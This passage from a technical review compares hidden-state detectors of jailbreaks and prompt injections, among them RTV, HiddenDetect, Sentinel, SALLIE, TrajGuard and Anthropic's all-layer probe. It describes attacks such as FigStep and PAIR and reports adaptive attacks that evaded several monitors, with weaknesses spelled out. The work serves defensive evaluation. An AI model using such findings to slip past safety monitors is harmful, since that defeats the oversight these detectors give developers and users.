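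The two columns measure slightly different things. RTV's figures are detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, counting both harmless and harmful prompts as legitimate. JBShield's listed accuracies are probably detection rates too. If so, the F1 scores published with them imply that JBShield flagged between almost none and about 7% of harmless prompts, depending on the attack. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same prompts at the same false positive rate.

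The figures are also imprecise because there were only 50 prompts per attack. RTV flagged 29 of the 50 PAIR prompts, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 43% to 72%. Even a result of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. The advantages of one to five points are therefore too small to mean much, but RTV's weakness on AutoDAN and PAIR is probably real.

How much that weakness matters depends on which prompts RTV missed. Only 30% of PAIR attacks succeeded on this model without a defence. If the same share of the 50 test prompts would have worked, 15 were dangerous. The 21 prompts that RTV missed could include all 15 or none of them. Testing each prompt on the undefended model and reporting RTV's detection rate for the successful ones would settle this.

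### What an alarm means

RTV flags prompts that differ from both of its calibration groups, rather than checking for harm or for the marks of a particular attack. Like JBShield, it lets plain harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them.

How safe this is depends on the model. Arditi and colleagues report that, without a jailbreak, three Llama-2 models each answered at most 0.5% of plain harmful requests from HarmBench, while three Qwen models answered between 7% and 9.5%. A service using a model like these Qwen models would need a separate check for plain harmful requests.

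The design also assumes that if a prompt's profile resembles that of a plain harmful request, the model will treat it like one. Nothing guarantees this, because the profile contains only 15 numbers, all computed from refusal directions. A jailbreak could keep those numbers within the normal range for harmful prompts and work through some other part of the model. The detector also misses jailbreaks whose profiles resemble those of harmless prompts, which Derya and Sunar think is why RTV does badly on PAIR and AutoDAN.

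RTV may have scored perfectly on Zulu and Base64 prompts because it detects something about how they get past refusal, or because it detects that they aren't in ordinary English. Its harmless calibration prompts are English instructions from Alpaca, and a harmless question in Zulu might be just as far from them as a harmful one. Derya and Sunar did not test any harmless Zulu or Base64 prompts, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, RTV would block many harmless prompts from Zulu speakers.

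A simple check would be to translate the 100 harmless test prompts into Zulu and count the alarms. If there were many, a service could add harmless Zulu prompts to the calibration set. This might make RTV less sensitive, because a more varied group has larger variances, so a jailbreak with the same profile would usually be at a smaller distance from it. Giving Zulu prompts their own group would avoid this, but each added group creates another region of profiles that RTV accepts.

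### When the attacker knows the detector

Derya and Sunar ran two adaptive tests on Llama-3-8B in which the attacker knew everything about RTV, including its directions, means, covariances and threshold. Each test used 100 harmful requests. The attacker got a harmful answer without triggering an alarm on 4% of requests in one test and 7% in the other. The attack on JBShield had succeeded up to 53.4% of the time and needed about a thirteenth as many steps. With 100 requests, an observed rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%, which is still a large improvement over JBShield.

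Researchers have evaded outlier detectors that use raw hidden states before, so attackers' low success against RTV in an adaptive test is more convincing if there is a good reason why RTV would be different. Derya and Sunar argue that the attacker has two incompatible goals. To get a harmful answer, the attacker must weaken the model's tendency to refuse, which they say pushes the layer-18 hidden state away from the refusal direction. To avoid an alarm, the attacker must also make the prompt resemble a harmless one, which they say requires a positive alignment with that direction.

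This argument doesn't fit the refusal direction as they define it, which is the usual harmful mean minus the harmless mean. With this definition, harmful calibration prompts must have the larger average projection at the token used to compute the direction:

$$r\cdot m_{\text{harmful}} - r\cdot m_{\text{harmless}} = r\cdot(m_{\text{harmful}}-m_{\text{harmless}}) = \lVert r\rVert^2 > 0$$

Derya and Sunar's plots show the opposite signs, with harmless prompts positive and harmful prompts negative. A cosine always has the same sign as the projection, so the plots can't be based on the direction as defined. Differences in vector length could distort an average cosine, but they probably don't explain a reversal across layers and tokens.

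Arditi and colleagues measured the same cosine in a small model, Qwen 1.8B, and found the expected order. They ran 128 harmful requests unaltered, with a random suffix, and with an adversarial suffix that stopped the model from refusing. The cosine with the refusal direction was very high for the unaltered requests and stayed high with the random suffix, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. They tested only one adversarial suffix on one model, but in that case the suffix that weakened refusal also made harmful requests resemble harmless ones.

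The plots are most likely reversed because someone subtracted the two means in the opposite order. If so, the detection results are unaffected. Reversing a direction changes the sign of a score for every prompt, including those that define the group means, so all Mahalanobis distances stay the same.

The explanation for the adaptive result does depend on the sign. With the direction as defined, refusal weakens as the alignment falls, and harmless prompts have a lower alignment than harmful ones. With the direction reversed, both relationships reverse. Either way, a harmful prompt that becomes less likely to trigger a refusal moves towards the harmless group, at least initially. A conflict appears only if we take the effect of weakening refusal from the definition but the position of harmless prompts from the plots.

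Derya and Sunar give another observation as evidence that evading RTV conflicts with weakening refusal. About 95% of the attack prompts weakened refusal enough to get an answer, but few evaded RTV, and every prompt that evaded it also got an answer. This suggests that evasion was the hard part, but it is little evidence about whether the goals conflict, because only 11 prompts evaded RTV in the two tests combined. Even if evading RTV and weakening refusal were unrelated, there would be a 57% chance that all 11 got an answer.

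RTV may instead be hard to evade because all 15 scores have to form a plausible combination, so moving towards the harmless group isn't enough. In the two-layer example, a prompt can match the harmless average exactly and still be at a distance of 5.37. An attacker who can change a prompt only one token at a time may struggle to control so many related scores. That difficulty depends on the attacker's method, unlike a true conflict between the goals, which would limit every method.

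The sign problem could also affect the 7% figure. If the code for the adaptive tests used inconsistent signs, one part of the attack would have counteracted another, and the tests would have underestimated what a competent attacker could do. The figure therefore needs independent replication, with the sign of the refusal direction checked first and with models other than Llama-3-8B.

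## In what other ways have layers been combined?

RTV evaluates the readings from all its layers jointly, which few other detectors do. Most others that read several layers, such as Latent Guard, add or average the layers' scores and flag a prompt based on the resulting number. Reading many layers is a separate design decision from evaluating them jointly, though "multi-layer" can describe either.

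### Summing one score over a range of layers

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Attackers can also use images to jailbreak these models. The FigStep attack, for example, puts a harmful request into a picture as the heading of an empty numbered list and asks the model to fill in the items.

HiddenDetect starts from a list of words instead of a difference between groups of prompts. The researchers collected a model's refusals of harmful image-and-text prompts and listed the tokens typical of them. The published list has 20 tokens, mostly words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous", but also "Subject". They then made a refusal vector $r$ with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the listed tokens and 0 for the rest.

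As in the JBShield study, multiplying by the model's output matrix $W$ turns the last token's hidden state into token scores, which the detector compares with the refusal vector:

$$F_\ell = \cos\big(W^\top h_\ell,\; r\big)$$

Suppose the vocabulary contained only "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "cake", so that $r$ is (1, 1, 0, 0). A hidden state with token scores (3, 1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.89 with $r$, and one with scores (1, 0, 3, 0) has a cosine of 0.22.

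To choose the layers, Jiang's group averaged $F_\ell$ separately over a few safe and a few unsafe prompts. They kept all layers from the first to the last at which the gap between the two averages was larger than at the model's final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these were layers 16 to 29. A prompt's score is the sum of its $F_\ell$ values over these layers, with the first and last counted at half weight. HiddenDetect needs no training beyond this, but the unsafe prompts used to choose the layers included jailbreaks, one of them in FigStep's format.

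Averaged over four datasets, the AUROC was 0.92 on LLaVA, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL, compared with 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72 for the best competing method in the main comparison. Jiang and colleagues report no false positive rates.

The choice of layers also affected detection. On FigStep images, summing over the selected layers gave an AUROC of 0.83, summing over all layers gave 0.64, and leaving out the selected layers gave 0.50, which is chance. Using all layers presumably did worse because layers with little information add noise to the sum.

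The sum also discards the layer at which the refusal signal peaks, which the same researchers had found informative. In their plots, the signal peaked later for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. But if a peak moves from layer 20 to layer 25 and keeps its shape, the sum hardly changes. The sum does reflect their other finding, that the signal is weaker overall in jailbreaks, but this makes jailbreaks harder to detect, because HiddenDetect raises an alarm when the signal is strong.

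### Comparing layers in order to pick one

*Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its detector as amplifying differences between prompts by layer, module and token. The detector is trained on benign and plainly harmful prompts, but no jailbreaks, and is then tested on whether it can tell jailbreaks from benign prompts.

ALERT's layer step compares how hidden states are distributed for benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts at every layer. The distributions were furthest apart at the third and fourth layers, so the finished detector uses only the fourth, despite the term "layer-wise amplification".

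The module step concerns what to read there. Each layer of these models contains a feed-forward block, which computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry:

$$h = c \odot g$$

Lin's group calls $c$ the context features and $g$ the gating features. Detectors usually read the hidden state after $c$ and $g$ are multiplied, which can hide a difference between harmful and benign prompts. For example, if an entry of $c$ is 6 for harmful prompts and 1 for benign ones, but the matching entry of $g$ is 0.01 for both, the products are only 0.06 and 0.01. ALERT therefore reads $c$ and $g$ separately and trains a small classifier on each.

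Both classifiers need one vector per prompt, so the token step averages over all tokens, giving less weight to those that look unlike ordinary text. With $t_i$ for a token's features and $v$ for the average over tokens in the benign training prompts, the weight is:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert t_i - v\rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert t_j - v\rVert}}$$

In a two-token prompt with distances of 1 and 3, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. ALERT computes a second set of weights from the harmful training prompts and averages the two sets. A strange suffix or template should then contribute little, so the weighted average should mostly reflect the request itself. The detector averages the outputs of its two classifiers and picks the more probable label.

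Lin and colleagues tested ALERT on three attacks: AutoDAN, an optimisation method called Adaptive Attack, and CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. Average accuracy was 96% on Llama-3-8B, 90% on Vicuna-7B and 94% on Mistral-7B. Their main results don't include false positive rates, but some can be estimated from the accuracy and F1 scores. On Llama-3-8B, ALERT seems to have flagged 1 or 2% of benign prompts in one test and about 8% in another that used XSTest, a collection of safe prompts on sensitive subjects.

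Most of the gain came from the choice of module. In an experiment that added the steps one at a time on Llama-3-8B, the F1 against AutoDAN was 0 without amplification and after the layer step. It rose to 0.93 after the module step and 0.98 after the token step. The layer step helped more against CodeChameleon, where it raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.93.

The classifiers were trained without jailbreak prompts, but their designers used AutoDAN prompts to compare layers, and jailbreak prompts again to compare modules and tokens. The AutoDAN results are therefore a weaker test of unfamiliar attacks than the other two. JBShield averaged an F1 of only 0.04 on Llama-3-8B in this comparison, which is unsurprising because it needs jailbreak examples to compute one of its two directions.

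### Training one classifier on several layers

A classifier can take a list of hidden states from all the layers as input, which keeps the layers separate. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) takes this approach with a detector called Sentinel.

The researchers first trained a small probe at every layer and kept the layers where it separated harmful from benign prompts well. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the researchers then removed redundant layers. They altered harmful prompts, for example by adding "the following content is fictional" or a role-play instruction, and recorded how each layer's probe responded. Starting with the best layer, they added another only if its probe's pattern of responses differed enough from those of the layers already chosen. This left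 between five and eight layers per model, including layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Sentinel joins the last token's hidden states from these layers end to end, which gives 20,480 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, and trains one classifier on the result. In principle, this classifier can learn that a high reading at layer 6 is suspicious only when the reading at layer 20 is low. Whether it learns such a rule depends on the training prompts, which covered a narrow range. They consisted of 1,000 harmful descriptions derived from explicit images and 1,000 benign sentences of at most 20 words that an OpenAI model wrote about the warmth and comfort of home.

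On Labelled, a collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, Sentinel's reported accuracy was about 0.84 for all six models tested. A detector that flagged everything would do equally well, because about 84% of the collection is harmful. Sentinel's precision, detection rate and accuracy imply that it flagged nearly everything, including between 91% and 100% of the benign texts, depending on the model. With the threshold adjusted to give 1% false positives, it caught between 5% and 26% of the harmful texts.

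On three other collections, all of prompts for image generators, Sentinel raised no false alarms and caught between 76% and 99% of harmful prompts. These prompts are much closer to its training data, and the paper does not identify the benign prompts paired with them. On PIJ, described as 5,000 jailbreak prompts, Sentinel had an accuracy of 0.91, against 0.72 for JBShield and 0.67 for HiddenDetect. This accuracy is probably just a detection rate, since Liu, He and colleagues also say that their probes flag 91.1% of PIJ prompts. A detector that flags nearly all benign tweets could reach that rate without recognising jailbreaks. The classifier may have learned to recognise descriptions of pleasant homes and to treat most other text as harmful.

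They also ran an adaptive test in which the attacker optimised a suffix to get past the detector. The attack always succeeded against a version of Sentinel that read one layer, taking 13 steps on average. Against the full version, it succeeded at most 58% of the time within 500 steps. The attacker optimised only against the detector's score, not for a harmful answer, so these figures mainly measure evasion. The results suggest that a detector is harder to fool when it reads several layers, but a success rate of up to 58% means the protection is still weak.

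### Counting malicious neighbours

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, used a simpler classifier and much broader training data. Their detector covers jailbreaks and prompt injections, in text and in images. It stores the last token's hidden states from about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs. For a new input, it finds the $k$ stored examples with the most similar hidden states at each layer and computes the share of them that are malicious. It then averages over a continuous range of layers $L$:

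$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L} \frac{\text{malicious neighbours at layer } \ell}{k}$$

Suppose $k$ is 5 and there are three layers. An input with 5, 3 and 1 malicious neighbours at successive layers has shares of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.6. An input with 3 malicious neighbours at every layer also averages 0.6, so SALLIE treats the two alike, although only the first becomes less similar to known attacks in later layers.

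The best range of layers varied considerably with the model and the type of input. For text, Azov's group selected the first half of the layers in Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3.5-vision, but the second half in SmolVLM2. For images, they selected the second half in Gemma and only layers 8 to 15 in Phi. A range chosen on one model may therefore work poorly on another.

### A common test

Most papers on these detectors use their own test prompts and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare. Azov and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 1,559 malicious and 1,060 benign inputs. They also reset the thresholds of most of the other detectors the way they had set SALLIE's. On a separate validation set, they chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of benign inputs. They set separate thresholds for text and images.

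The competing methods still ran on different models. HiddenDetect used LLaVA, EEG-Defender used Vicuna-7B, and PIShield used Qwen2.5-7B. EEG-Defender measures how much closer a prompt is to known attacks than to benign prompts and averages the result over 24 layers. PIShield is a classifier that uses the hidden states of one layer. Neither EEG-Defender nor PIShield handles images, so for image inputs they used only the accompanying text.

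The closest comparison was with Representational Contrastive Scoring, a 2025 method by Hua, Li and colleagues. It first trains a small network at each layer to move benign and malicious examples apart. In the version tested, the score is the distance to the 40th-nearest benign example minus the distance to the 40th-nearest malicious one:

$$s(x) = d_{40}^{\text{benign}}(x) - d_{40}^{\text{malicious}}(x)$$

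An input at distances of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.5, which suggests an attack, and one with the distances reversed scores −0.5. Another version uses the Mahalanobis distance. Azov's group used the same models, hidden states and stored examples for the method as for SALLIE, and picked one layer for text and one for images. Training the small network involves randomness, so they ran it three times and averaged the results.

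These are the shares of attacks that each detector missed and of benign inputs that it flagged:

| Detector (model) | Missed: text jailbreaks | Missed: text injections | Missed: image jailbreaks | Missed: image injections | False positives: text | False positives: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect (LLaVA) | 17% | 70% | 100% | 91% | 2% | 0% |
| EEG-Defender (Vicuna) | 82% | 62% | 0% | 9% | 77% | 53% |
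| PIShield (Qwen2.5) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Contrastive scoring (Phi) | 17% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 32% | 9% |
| Contrastive scoring (Gemma) | 31% | 31% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 34% |
| SALLIE (Phi) | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE (Gemma) | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as a judge | 7% | 1% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 0.2% |

The threshold rule was meant to keep false positives at or below 0.1%, but the hidden-state detectors' false positive rates on new inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. PIShield flagged every benign input, yet its overall F1 of 0.70 was higher than HiddenDetect's 0.47. As in *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds set on one collection of benign inputs did not carry over to another, whether the detector read one layer or many.

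HiddenDetect's own paper reports an AUROC of 0.85 for FigStep images on a LLaVA model of the same size, with benign images from a collection called MM-Vet. Azov and colleagues also used FigStep and MM-Vet, and at their strict threshold HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep attacks. Both results can be correct, because a high AUROC does not guarantee any detections at a strict threshold. Azov and colleagues describe the HiddenDetect score differently from the original paper, but they say they used the published code.

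SALLIE's false positives on Phi show how sensitive its results are to the threshold. Full tuning on the validation set gave a threshold of 0.06 for images, so an average of less than one malicious neighbour in eleven was enough to flag an input, and 11% of benign images were flagged. A less specialised setup, which shared its layers and other settings with Gemma and used a threshold of 0.68, flagged none of the 460 benign images and missed 16 of 646 attacks.

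It is hard to say whether SALLIE or contrastive scoring works better. On Phi, contrastive scoring missed fewer text attacks but flagged 32% of benign text, compared with 0.5% for SALLIE, so they would need to be compared at the same false positive rate. Contrastive scoring was also unstable on text with Gemma, with F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32 in the three runs. Even if one method were clearly better, we still wouldn't know whether using more layers helps, because contrastive scoring also applies a trained network to its single layer, while SALLIE uses several layers without one.

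The "text jailbreaks" in this test may not be jailbreaks in the usual sense. They are 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, which Lin's group used as a source of plain harmful requests before adding an attack, and the SALLIE paper doesn't mention disguising them. On text, every hidden-state detector did worse overall than GPT-4.1-Mini, a separate model that read the prompt and gave a verdict. Hidden states had a clearer advantage on images, where SALLIE on Phi caught every attack and GPT-4.1-Mini missed about a quarter.

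### Following uncertainty through the prompt

Two further methods measure change, but along the sequence of tokens instead of from layer to layer. The first uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

Applying the output matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state gives a rough prediction from that layer. If the prediction gives four possible tokens 25% each, its entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one token 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

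*What Intermediate Layers Know* computes an entropy for every position in the prompt at eight evenly spaced layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. For each layer, it then measures monotonicity, the share of steps from the first token to the last in which the entropy moves in the expected direction, up or down. If the entropy is expected to fall, the sequence 5, 4, 3, 2 has a monotonicity of 1 and the sequence 2, 5, 3, 4 has a monotonicity of 1/3, though both average 3.5.

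Monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model. The method trains no classifier, but it needs labelled prompts to find whether entropy falls or rises for harmful prompts. Entropy tended to fall on Llama and Qwen and rise on Gemma. The researchers set no threshold and reported no false positive rate. They scored each layer separately and left a combined detector to future work.

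The label "jailbreak" may again be misleading, because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the researchers don't mention disguising them. When they replaced the ordinary benign prompts with ones written to resemble harmful requests, average AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. An AUROC below 0.5 means the benign prompts tended to be scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the measure responds to how a prompt is built, not to whether it is harmful.

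### Watching the answer take shape

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined hidden states after the model had begun to reply. They found that the hidden states of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of benign prompts at the end of the prompt, but moved towards the harmful group as the model wrote its answer. Chua's group had similarly found that the harm signal for PAIR jailbreaks returned during the harmful answer.

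TrajGuard describes benign and malicious prompts by a mean and a covariance matrix at each of eight layers, using 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. For every new token of the answer, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to each group at each layer and takes the difference:

$$r_{\ell,t} = d^{\text{benign}}_{\ell,t} - d^{\text{malicious}}_{\ell,t}$$

A positive value means that the hidden state is closer to the malicious group. TrajGuard smooths these values over the last eight tokens, discarding extremes, and averages them over the layers. It then blends the result $a_t$ with the previous score:

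$$p_t = \alpha\, a_t + (1-\alpha)\, p_{t-1}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a previous score of 2 and a new value of 6 would give a score of 4, so one odd token has a limited effect. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and uses a language model, by default the one generating the answer, to check whether the text so far is safe. TrajGuard ends the answer if the text is judged unsafe and otherwise resets the score.

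Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this against 12 attacks on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average attack success rate fell from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B, and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might evade it.

TrajGuard's advertised false positive rate, below about 1.5%, is the increase over the undefended model's rate. On XSTest, undefended Vicuna-7B already had a false positive rate of 37%, presumably because the model itself refused many of these safe prompts, and TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points. On ordinary Alpaca instructions, the rate was zero with and without TrajGuard.

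The judge is essential to this result. With the hidden-state score alone, false positives on the two benign sets rose by 18.4 points over the undefended model, compared with 1 point for the full system. Running the judge every 40 tokens, without the hidden-state score, also added 1 point, but delayed each answer by 750 milliseconds, compared with 190 for the full system. The paper does not report how many attacks each version stopped in this experiment. These figures suggest that the hidden-state score mainly saves time by determining when the judge runs.

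Waiting for the answer also means that the model writes part of it before TrajGuard detects the attack. TrajGuard intervened after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but after about 86 for DeepInception, which uses nested stories. A service that displays text as the model writes it would have shown the user a paragraph by then.

### Many layers or one distribution

TrajGuard describes a distribution at each of eight layers, but not how the layers vary together. Averaging can hide a rare combination of readings when each reading is ordinary on its own, as can adding up distances, which Lee and colleagues did. By contrast, the Mahalanobis version of contrastive scoring compares a hidden state with whole groups of examples, but at only one layer.

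The contrastive score subtracts one distance from another, so an input equally far from the benign and malicious groups scores zero, however unusual it is. RTV would flag that input if it were far enough from both. Sentinel gives all its layers to one classifier but trains it to separate two kinds of prompt, so an unfamiliar profile can fall on either side of the boundary.

Of the detectors in this table, only RTV both reads several layers and measures how far their combination lies from ordinary prompts:

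| Detector | Layers | Tokens | Measurement | Rule for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | One per concept | Last | Cosine between a concept direction and the difference from a group mean | Both scores reach their thresholds |
| HiddenDetect | A selected range | Last | Cosine with a vector of refusal words | Sum over layers passes a threshold |
| ALERT | The fourth | All, weighted | Two parts of the feed-forward block | Average of two classifiers |
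| Sentinel | Five to eight, selected to differ | Last | Whole hidden states | One classifier on the joined list |
| SALLIE | A selected range | Last | Share of malicious neighbours | Average over layers reaches a threshold |
| Contrastive scoring, as tested by Azov and colleagues | One for text, one for images | Last | Distance to benign examples minus distance to malicious ones | Difference passes a threshold |
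| Entropy trend | Eight, each scored separately | All of the prompt | How steadily entropy rises or falls | None set |
| TrajGuard | Eight | Those of the answer | Difference between two Mahalanobis distances | Smoothed average stays high for three tokens and a judge agrees |
| RTV | Three | Last five | Cosine with the refusal direction | Whole profile is too far from both groups |

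## Does reading more layers improve detection?

The most direct test is to vary how many layers a detector reads while keeping everything else the same. Only a few papers include this comparison, and their results differ. Extra layers added little to RTV or to a detector called SingProbe, but substantially improved Anthropic's detector, according to Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Reflection AI built detectors that read a single layer, and improved them mainly by changing how the detectors combine readings from different tokens.

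### RTV with fewer layers and fewer tokens

Derya and Sunar tested several versions of RTV on the 164 prompts they had made to evade JBShield:

| Layers | Tokens | Numbers in the profile | Prompts detected (of 164) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 5 | 160 | 0.992 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 113 | 0.946 |
| 32 | 5 | 5 | 156 | 0.987 |
| 18, 32 | 5 | 10 | 163 | 0.996 |
| 18, 25, 32 | 5 | 15 | 164 | 0.995 |
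| 18, 22, 25, 29, 32 | 5 | 25 | 164 | 0.996 |
| 18, 25, 32 | 3 | 9 | 163 | 0.992 |
| 18, 25, 32 | 2 | 6 | 158 | 0.985 |
| 18, 25, 32 | 1 | 3 | 152 | 0.976 |

Layer 18 alone missed four prompts, and the standard three layers missed none. This difference could easily be due to chance. If two equally good detectors gave different results on four prompts, one of them would be right on all four one time in eight.

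On these prompts, reading more tokens seems to have helped more than reading more layers, although Derya and Sunar present RTV mainly as a multi-layer defence. With three layers but only the last token, RTV missed 12 prompts. By the same reasoning, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 2,000 times. RTV caught 160 prompts with five tokens at layer 18, compared with 152 with one token at all three layers.

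They say more tokens help because the suffix has less influence on positions farther from the end. If all five tokens belong to the chat template, as they may on this model, a simpler explanation is that five noisy readings of the model's tendency to refuse are more reliable than one.

All of these versions use the same rule for raising an alarm. The closest match to JBShield would be RTV with one layer and one token, which Derya and Sunar don't report. The nearest version they report, with three layers and one token, caught 93% of prompts that JBShield almost always missed. Much of RTV's gain over JBShield therefore probably comes from the outlier rule and the extra tokens. Extra layers might matter more in a detector that reads only one token, since it would have more room to improve.

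JBShield's near-zero detection rate is also a poor baseline, because the attack kept changing each prompt until JBShield stopped flagging it. A detector that measured something moderately different could have caught many of the finished prompts. The comparison shows that RTV detects this attack's effect on hidden states, but it exaggerates how much better RTV is in general.

The attack's choice of layers also makes the result harder to interpret. Every version of the attack altered hidden states at layer 18 or layer 32, the two layers that work well alone. Layer 25, which no version targeted, caught only 69% of the prompts. An attacker who targeted some other layer might get past a detector that reads only layer 18, in which case reading more layers would help. Reporting each layer's detection rate separately for the prompts optimised at layer 18 and at layer 32 would show whether this concern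 is justified.

The test also can't show much benefit from extra layers, because one layer already catches nearly every jailbreak prompt at a 5% false positive rate. At 1%, the full detector caught only 81% of the prompts, and at 5% it missed many AutoDAN and PAIR prompts. Derya and Sunar don't compare layers in either of these harder settings. Judging by AUROC, a second layer may help. Adding layer 32 to layer 18 cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 0.76% to 0.36%. But then adding layer 25 raised it to 0.54%, which Derya and Sunar attribute to noise in the larger covariance matrix.

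They also did not run their adaptive attack on a one-layer version of RTV. Sentinel provides better evidence on this point, because Liu, He and colleagues could always evade its one-layer version but evaded the full version at most 58% of the time. Reading more layers doesn't guarantee protection, though. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested one probe at layer 8 of a model and another at layer 16. The layer-8 probe blocked 21 of 100 plain harmful prompts and the layer-16 probe blocked 89. Neither blocked any of 300 adaptively attacked prompts, so flagging a prompt when either probe raised an alarm would not have blocked any either.

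### A probe that reads every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic trained it to recognise exchanges in which the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads the user's prompt and then the model's reply as it is generated, so it can stop an answer partway through.

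For each token, the probe concatenates the hidden states from all layers, which means joining them end to end into one long vector. It then multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds the results:

$$z_t = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $w_\ell$ holds the weights for that layer, $b$ is a constant, and $L$ is the number of layers. A higher $z_t$ means the exchange looks more harmful.

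This takes one multiplication and one addition per number. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The extra computation is therefore a weak reason to avoid reading more layers, at least once the probe is in use.

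A single odd token could push $z_t$ above the threshold, so during training the researchers average it over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 8 and each of the 15 before it scores −1, the average is −0.44, still on the harmless side of zero. In use, the probe replaces this window with a running average like TrajGuard's, which requires storing only one number.

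The other change concerns the training labels. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Suppose two exchanges have the same opening and only one goes on to become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though there is nothing wrong with it. The researchers instead weight the training error at each token by its smoothed score:

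$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Smoothed scores of −2, 0 and 2 at three positions get weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. In a harmful exchange, a low score for the opening therefore adds almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring position dominates, so a confident false alarm adds a large penalty. This suits a detector that monitors an answer as it is generated, because one alarm is enough to cut the answer off.

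Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to get past a model's safeguards so that developers can find the weaknesses. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used in training. The team set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and every version that read fewer layers did worse.

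In the same tests, the probe did best when trained with both smoothing and weighting, worse with only one, and worst with neither. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

### Why extra layers might help a learned probe

The Anthropic comparison is the best evidence that extra layers can help, because it varies the number of layers within one design and measures success under a strict limit on refusals. It does not show that harmful exchanges follow a distinctive path through the model, since an extra layer can help even if its own reading is unrelated to harm.

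Suppose a reading at layer A is one standard deviation higher for harmful exchanges than for harmless ones, while a reading at layer B has the same average in both groups. If the readings are normally distributed, a threshold on A with 5% false positives catches only 26% of harmful exchanges. If topic and style also move both readings up and down together, with a correlation of 0.9, subtracting B from A cancels most of this shared variation. The gap between the groups stays the same, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.45 and the detection rate rises to 72%.

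A probe with weights for both layers can learn this subtraction from labelled examples. A detector that adds the two readings, as HiddenDetect does with its layers, would do worse than one that used A alone. This may partly explain why reading more layers helps some detectors and hurts others.

Extra layers also give a linear probe more weights to adjust, so its gain could partly reflect a more flexible classifier. A classifier can gain flexibility in other ways. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored. A detector made by retraining only the model's final layer beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. A useful control for the all-layer probe would be a more flexible classifier that reads one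 layer.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from adding layers. Its detector read one, two, three, five or eight layers, with the same architecture and training recipe each time. The AUROC stayed between 0.956 and 0.958 for users' requests and between 0.965 and 0.968 for the model's replies. The final layer alone reached 0.965 on replies. Extra layers helped more with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), where the AUROC rose from 0.775 with one layer to 0.796 with three and 0.799 with eight.

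These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. AUROC reflects every possible threshold, so detection at a 0.1% refusal rate can improve a lot while AUROC barely changes. The models and test prompts also differed. Still, SingProbe's results strongly suggest that a safety detector can work well without combining layers.

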